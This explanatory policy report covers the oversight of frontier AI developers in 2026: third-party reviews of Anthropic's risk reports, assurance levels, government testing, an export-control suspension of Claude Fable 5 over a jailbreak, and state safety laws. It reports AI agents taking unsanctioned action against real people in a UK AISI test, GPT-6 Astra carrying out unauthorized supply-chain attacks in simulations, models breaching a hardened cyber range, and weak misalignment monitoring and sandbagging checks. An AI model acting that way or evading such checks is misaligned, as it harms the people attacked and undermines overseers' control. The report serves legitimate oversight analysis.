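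Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed it anyway, because the partners were credible, the investigations were worthwhile and OpenAI was acting voluntarily. But OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the stronger promise. A pilot can expand, but while its scope is fixed, evaluators can miss problems just outside it that broader access would give them a chance to find.

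Google and Meta have also allowed some inside access, joining Anthropic and OpenAI in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. xAI did not participate. Companies could meet the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor while offering far less access than Anthropic gives METR.

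### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20.

METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called its review "relatively lightweight." It did not have employee-like access because Anthropic had engaged it before announcing that access. The older terms also let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change METR's conclusions.

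Most of the report's eight claims support one of three reasons for thinking the risk is low: the models may be unable to do serious harm unnoticed, they may have no tendency to try, or monitoring and other safeguards may stop them if they do try. Anthropic did not put equal weight on every claim. It rated safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden misalignment that affected its behavior everywhere.

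METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. A company can strengthen its safeguards as its models improve, but reassurance based on the models' inability to cause a catastrophe unnoticed weakens with every more capable model. METR was judging the models of July, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, less than three weeks after the review appeared.

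METR's doubts about the safeguards came partly from examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the published version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not overturn the overall conclusion, but they changed the basis for it. Someone who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

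METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." This is compatible with a best guess that the risk is low, because a best guess can be very uncertain. METR was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic lists similar limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, might change suddenly as they grow, and might recognize tests more often than it expects.

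A hypothetical example shows how much an assessment's chance of missing a high risk matters. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. The assessment comes back "low," as it would 95% of the time if the risk were low. If it would also come back "low" 60% of the time when the risk was high, your estimate should fall only to about 6.6%. If it would miss a high risk just 5% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 0.6%. The first assessment would be of little use, even though both gave the same result.

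METR had reached a similar split verdict in May. The February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." Based on the report alone, METR would likely have disagreed that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's reasoning inadequate, so recording only whether it agreed would leave out that criticism.

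### More access, and more to redact

METR had much deeper access for another project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

Bot Mutiny summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's main composite benchmark had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

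With estimates this far apart, people would want to see the other evidence, but they mostly can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table is much better than a silent redaction because it shows people how much they are taking on trust, though it doesn't let them check the redacted evidence.

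Anthropic left untouched a review that it could have vetoed, but heavily redacted the one for which it had opened its files. A simple explanation is that a team that studies computing budgets for eleven weeks learns far more trade secrets than reviewers who read one document. Deep access makes an evaluator's judgment better informed, but the redactions that come with it make that judgment harder for anyone else to verify.

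Access still revealed a difference that the public could not have found alone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public August report put the research speed-up below a factor of 2, while the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

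Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate other developers. Publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race worse, which is a serious reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but not from everyone. A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined, citing commercial sensitivity. On December 4 the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked again, requesting a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. If Anthropic agrees, elected officials could examine the evidence without giving it to the company's competitors.

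### Four levels of assurance

These engagements differ so much that people learn very little from the phrase "independently assessed." Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels to make the phrase more precise. Each level depends on what auditors can see, how much they have to take the company's word for, and how confident they can be in the result.

| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | Confidence |
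|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some non-public information | The company's written statements about its training and organization | Can catch some errors concerning one system |
| 2: Moderate | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety and incident documents; interviews across departments | That the records and samples are genuine | Can catch errors in wider company practices, but is less likely to catch fraud |
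| 3: High | Full access to the internals of all models; detailed logs; authority to examine any area of concern | Much less, since logs carry cryptographic proof of their origin | Can detect subtler errors and begins to address deliberate deception |
| 4: Very high | Continuous verification across systems, hardware and governance | Not even the company's honesty | Can rule out significant deception, to a standard fit for a treaty |

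A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months, and a level 2 audit takes months at least. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. They also use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. At level 3, a lead auditor would stay for years and bring in many subcontractors.

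In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at level 1. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and expected it to become achievable in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. A level 4 auditor would have to show that the company was not hiding anything important, which is far harder than confirming that what it disclosed is accurate.

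The scale is older than the arrangements of late 2026, so their placements here are inferred from their published terms and are not official ratings. METR's June test of Mythos 5 reached level 1 at most. The October review of misalignment risk is hard to place, because METR scrutinized the company's reasoning, which most testers never see, but relied on a single document. The study of research acceleration came closest to level 2, with its interviews, computing records and eleven weeks on site. But it covered only one question, and level 2 requires a broader look at the company's practices.

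METR's continuing arrangement with Anthropic could reach level 2 if its six staff members examine a wide enough range of areas. It probably falls short of level 3 because ordinary employees can't open every file, so employee-like access doesn't give evaluators authority to examine every area of concern. Anthropic could also end the arrangement.

OpenAI's pilots seem to combine some level 2 access with the narrow focus of level 1. Apollo will follow models from training into internal use, but only to look for one family of behaviors, and Transluce's six weeks would be short even for a modest audit. Together, the four assessors could cover more of OpenAI than METR's six people can cover of Anthropic. But a level 2 audit of the company would also require someone to combine their findings and look for gaps between their scopes. Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a lead auditor.

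## Government testing and emergency intervention

Two government bodies regularly test frontier models before release: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI. Both depend on the developers' consent. Unlike an evaluator working under contract, who can report a fault but cannot make the company fix it, a government can also pass laws and issue orders. When the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, it used an export law.

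### How CAISI and UK AISI get their models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its access comes from agreements with individual companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary.

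Under these agreements, CAISI can test models both before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

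The results inform the government and help companies make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements." The announcement contains no promise to publish the results and no mention of a power to delay a release.

UK AISI is a research organization inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. It also relies on companies' agreement for access to their models. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations," signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Neither body's published arrangements give it the power to demand a model from an unwilling company or to stop a launch.

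Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

UK AISI publishes many of its findings, sometimes after customers already have the model. On September 28, for instance, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 25 days earlier, carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The UK government says the institute has also helped companies fix problems privately before launch, so public reports can understate its influence. But a company that resented a harsh report could give the institute less access next time.

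Government testing has its own risks. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and changed its test environment's security. Any law that gave government testers more dangerous or earlier-stage models would also have to fund secure places to run them.

### Testing Astra on a hardened network

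On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

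*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range representing a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The corporate, management and research systems each have their own directory of accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects the machines.

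Each model started on a Linux computer with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. The testers gave it only an objective, which was to take control of the Windows systems in the research division by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password.

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
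|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would complete all 12 about one time in 20, so a perfect score does not show that a model never fails. But the gap between the Astra models and Sol is far too large to be luck.

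The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this kind of behavior in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- **No safeguards on the models.** The testers had switched off the cyber protections that public versions have.
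- **No active defenders.** Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack.
- **Weaker Windows security.** One set of protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward.
- **A better starting position than intended.** A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

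The router error matters most for interpreting the result because it let the models skip a stage of the attack. The test is therefore better evidence that they can defeat a network's inner defenses than that they can break in from outside. The simulated network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But Zorz notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' results. Such results are also harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested.

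UK AISI said the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cyber risk. One of the two ways a model can qualify for that rating is by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and Zero Energy comes close to testing this.

Evidence for the other ability, exploiting unknown flaws in real-world systems, is more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite." Either ability alone is enough for a Critical rating, so these results do not contradict OpenAI's decision.

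An outside check on a company's rating is valuable, especially when a lower rating would save the company trouble. But UK AISI's check appeared almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If UK AISI had concluded that the rating or the safeguards were wrong, it would have had to persuade OpenAI or another authority to act.

### The voluntary window in the June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a process for examining powerful models before release.

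The agencies develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities and set how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

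These provisions are all voluntary, and Section 3(c) of the order bars using them to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The process covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify without them. The benchmarks are classified, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate." The order does not specify any consequences for a bad result.

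The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but thinks it builds significant institutions. That is a fair reading, since agencies with benchmarks, trained staff and an established routine could run a mandatory system much sooner than agencies starting from nothing. The framework was due on August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In August, Londoño of the Cato Institute criticized a voluntary testing framework that the government had not published.

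### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license. The order and the license requirement were legally compatible because the order left agencies' existing powers unchanged, and Commerce relied on one of those powers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
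| June 9 | Date on the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for any foreign national's access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected organizations to use Mythos 5, while the controls on Fable 5 remain |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

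Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

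Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited this risk as the reason. But the letter did not explain what made these two models more dangerous than others. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut out Americans too.

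Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to public reports summarized by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned officials that the technique unlocked unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

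Outsiders could not settle the question because Commerce did not publish its evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it pointed out that the US government and UK AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of requests. The government then acted days after the model's release.

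At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce and cited CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer suggests that CAISI, which cannot stop a release itself, can inform the bureau's decisions to do so.

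Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to get the models back. According to Free Press Journal, the company said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong." Anthropic also promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

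Blocking one technique 99% of the time shows little about how well Fable resists others. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it suspects that no developer can currently prevent every bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a suspension, the government would essentially have to halt every new frontier model. Commerce never said publicly what level of resistance would have been enough, so other developers could not tell whether their models would pass.

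### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Commerce partly eased its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and it limited the launch at officials' request without waiting for a letter. It called the limited release a "short-term step" toward wider release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

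OpenAI could formally have refused this request, but it had just seen its main competitor lose two flagship models overnight. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

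The threat makes the voluntary window much more effective than its text alone would. A developer that skips the window risks losing its newest product for weeks, which could cost far more than a 30-day review. But the size of that risk depends on what one department decides at the time and on a legal theory that developers or their customers could challenge in court.

### Why export control fits safety review badly

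Commerce's legal theory has several weak points. The department has long held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on three advisory opinions that its export bureau issued to that effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide license requirement on that ground unprecedented.

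A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, asked a court to strike down the order as beyond the government's authority.

Even if a court upheld the theory, export control would be a poor tool for deciding whether a model is safe, because it concerns who gets access. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept serving American customers, including any who meant to misuse the model, while shutting out a hospital's security team in Canada. American staff could also have kept using the models inside Anthropic, where a misaligned one might do the most damage. Export control is therefore poorly suited to dangers that begin during training or internal deployment.

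The order also hurt people using the models for defense. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies lost cyber capabilities while the models were unavailable. A review of both the benefits and risks of access might have led the government to start with the trusted-partner list that Commerce approved two weeks later.

The main argument for the export power is speed. Commerce acted within days of the launch, while a new law or formal rule could have taken months. If the jailbreak had been as serious as early reports suggested, a quick but overly broad suspension could have been much better than a careful one that came too late. Anthropic could not promise that a serious bypass would never appear.

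However, Commerce gained some of this speed by leaving out checks on its judgement. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not need their sign-off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters are common in the semiconductor trade, where they usually concern particular buyers. Extending one to every foreign national was new. The Department of War had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some to suspect the government was singling the company out. Commerce could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its reasons and a standard that applied to everyone.

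Members of both parties questioned the approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

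Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The disagreement was over the standard, the evidence and the procedure, which a statute could specify before the next emergency. Several bills in Congress would give a regulator the power to block a release.

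No statute would make every release reversible, though. The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies can keep running anywhere. UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability suggests that a suspension may provide only a few months before similar abilities are available in models with published weights, which no government can withdraw.

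### The powers of the Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump announced in October 2026, has told developers to report incidents and, in December, agreed with six companies on deadlines for steps under their voluntary accord. As of early December, it had no publicly known legal power of its own to demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. If a company misses the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, the task force will have to rely on persuasion or ask an agency with legal powers, such as the Commerce Department, to step in.

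## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California can sue a company that fails to report an incident, while the White House task force can only ask for the report. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of it, often word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively set a national standard, because developers will run their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere.

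### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach it in about 12 days.

A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer." It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold little would be exempt from most of the law. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its few duties would face no fine under that clause.

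The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

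### What companies must do and what they must disclose

| Duty | Who has it | What the company must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Write its own rules, publish them and follow them | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Disclose information when it releases a model | The public, with redactions |
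| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Disclose its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | State officials |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Disclose a critical safety incident within 15 days | State officials |
| Honesty | All frontier developers | Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Not applicable |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Allow certain staff to report dangers, and not punish them for it | The officials or managers who receive the report |

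The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

SB 53's duty to comply with the framework can affect how a company trains or releases a model more than any other part of the law. The other duties mostly concern information. The law does not require a particular test or safeguard, set a maximum level of risk or make a company wait before a release.

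A transparency report from a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The developer can publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before customers start using the model.

A large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes. The state's information about an internal model therefore depends on how often and how carefully the company chooses to assess it.

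Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

### Incidents that do not have to be reported

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
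- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

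These definitions leave out most near misses. Stealing the weights of even the most dangerous model would not fall under the first category if the thief had not yet hurt anyone. According to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments to the bill, legislators had narrowed some categories to events that result in harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to meet the reporting threshold.

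A narrow definition of a reportable incident reduces the number of trivial reports officials receive. But aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and if a rule requires reports only after injuries, the state gets its best evidence after the harm it wanted to prevent has occurred.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not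 receive it.

A protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that reporting the problem contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that so few people qualify for them. Late amendments removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how such changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Employees who don't qualify keep their rights under California's general labor law to report violations, but an engineer outside the risk team would not have SB 53's protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists,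 such as the ones behind Axios's November report on unreleased models.

### How a company could comply with a weak framework

SB 53 follows the approach described earlier, in which companies manage their own risks and officials can check their claims. A previous California report on frontier AI policy called this "trust but verify." Singer, Ziosi and colleagues value the evidence this approach produces, which could help legislators write better rules later.

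The company writes the standard, and the state can punish only departures from it. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures.

Suppose a fictional large developer called Larkfield publishes a framework that covers all ten topics. Under the framework, a model counts as dangerous only if it can produce a working biological weapon with no human help. Staff check this by asking the model 20 questions, the head of sales reviews the answers, and the company uses outside assessors "where appropriate."

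Larkfield's next model cannot build a weapon alone, but it would greatly help someone with a biology degree. Anthropic's lower biology threshold would call for blocking classifiers and access controls at this point. The model passes under Larkfield's framework, and Larkfield releases it with a truthful transparency report that summarizes the 20-question test and states that no outsiders took part. A month later, a researcher shows that the model gives dangerous laboratory advice, but Larkfield has no incident to report because nobody has been hurt.

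The attorney general would struggle to find a violation because Larkfield wrote a framework, published it and followed it. The state might have a case if the company had told the public the model was safe while knowing it was not, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

Suppose a more careful rival promises that outside evaluators will test every model for three weeks, then releases one after two weeks. It could be fined for breaking its own framework, even though its model received far more scrutiny than Larkfield's. SB 53 therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer, and a cautious lawyer might advise the rival to promise less next time.

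Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions." That is somewhat too harsh, since the law also requires companies to carry out the intentions they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a more precise criticism. It accepts that companies are bound by their own commitments but finds no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so the state would have to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

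Publication creates some pressure, because anyone could compare Larkfield's framework with Anthropic's, and customers, insurers and journalists might ask awkward questions. That pressure works better against an obviously absurd rule than against one whose weakness only a biologist would notice.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

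A fine deters a company that weighs costs and benefits only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the violation saves. Suppose, using fictional numbers, that a new model will earn $5 million a day and that finishing the tests promised in the framework would delay it by four days. Skipping the tests saves $20 million. If the state were certain to catch the company and impose the maximum fine of $1 million, the company would still come out $19 million ahead. If the state caught one such violation in four, the expected fine would be only $250,000.

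The same $1 million fine is large enough to make companies publish documents but much too small, by itself, to make them delay a valuable release. If leaving out a transparency report saved a company $200,000, the fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above 20%. The actual chance would be far higher, because anyone can see that a report is missing.

The state might count several violations in one episode, though SB 53 does not explain how to count them. Even at the maximum fine, it would take 21 violations to exceed the $20 million. A company could also lose customers, staff or investors because of a lawsuit, and these losses could matter more than the fine to a developer that is selling shares to the public.

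### How the New York and Illinois laws differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6.

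All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and almost the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe that one occurred |
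| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

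The higher fines for repeat violations don't change the earlier calculation much. In New York or Illinois, a developer would have to be fined the maximum for eight violations before the total exceeded a saving of $20 million.

The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some of the New York act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. To implement the act, New York is creating an office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers, and large developers will pay for it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets this office write rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident.

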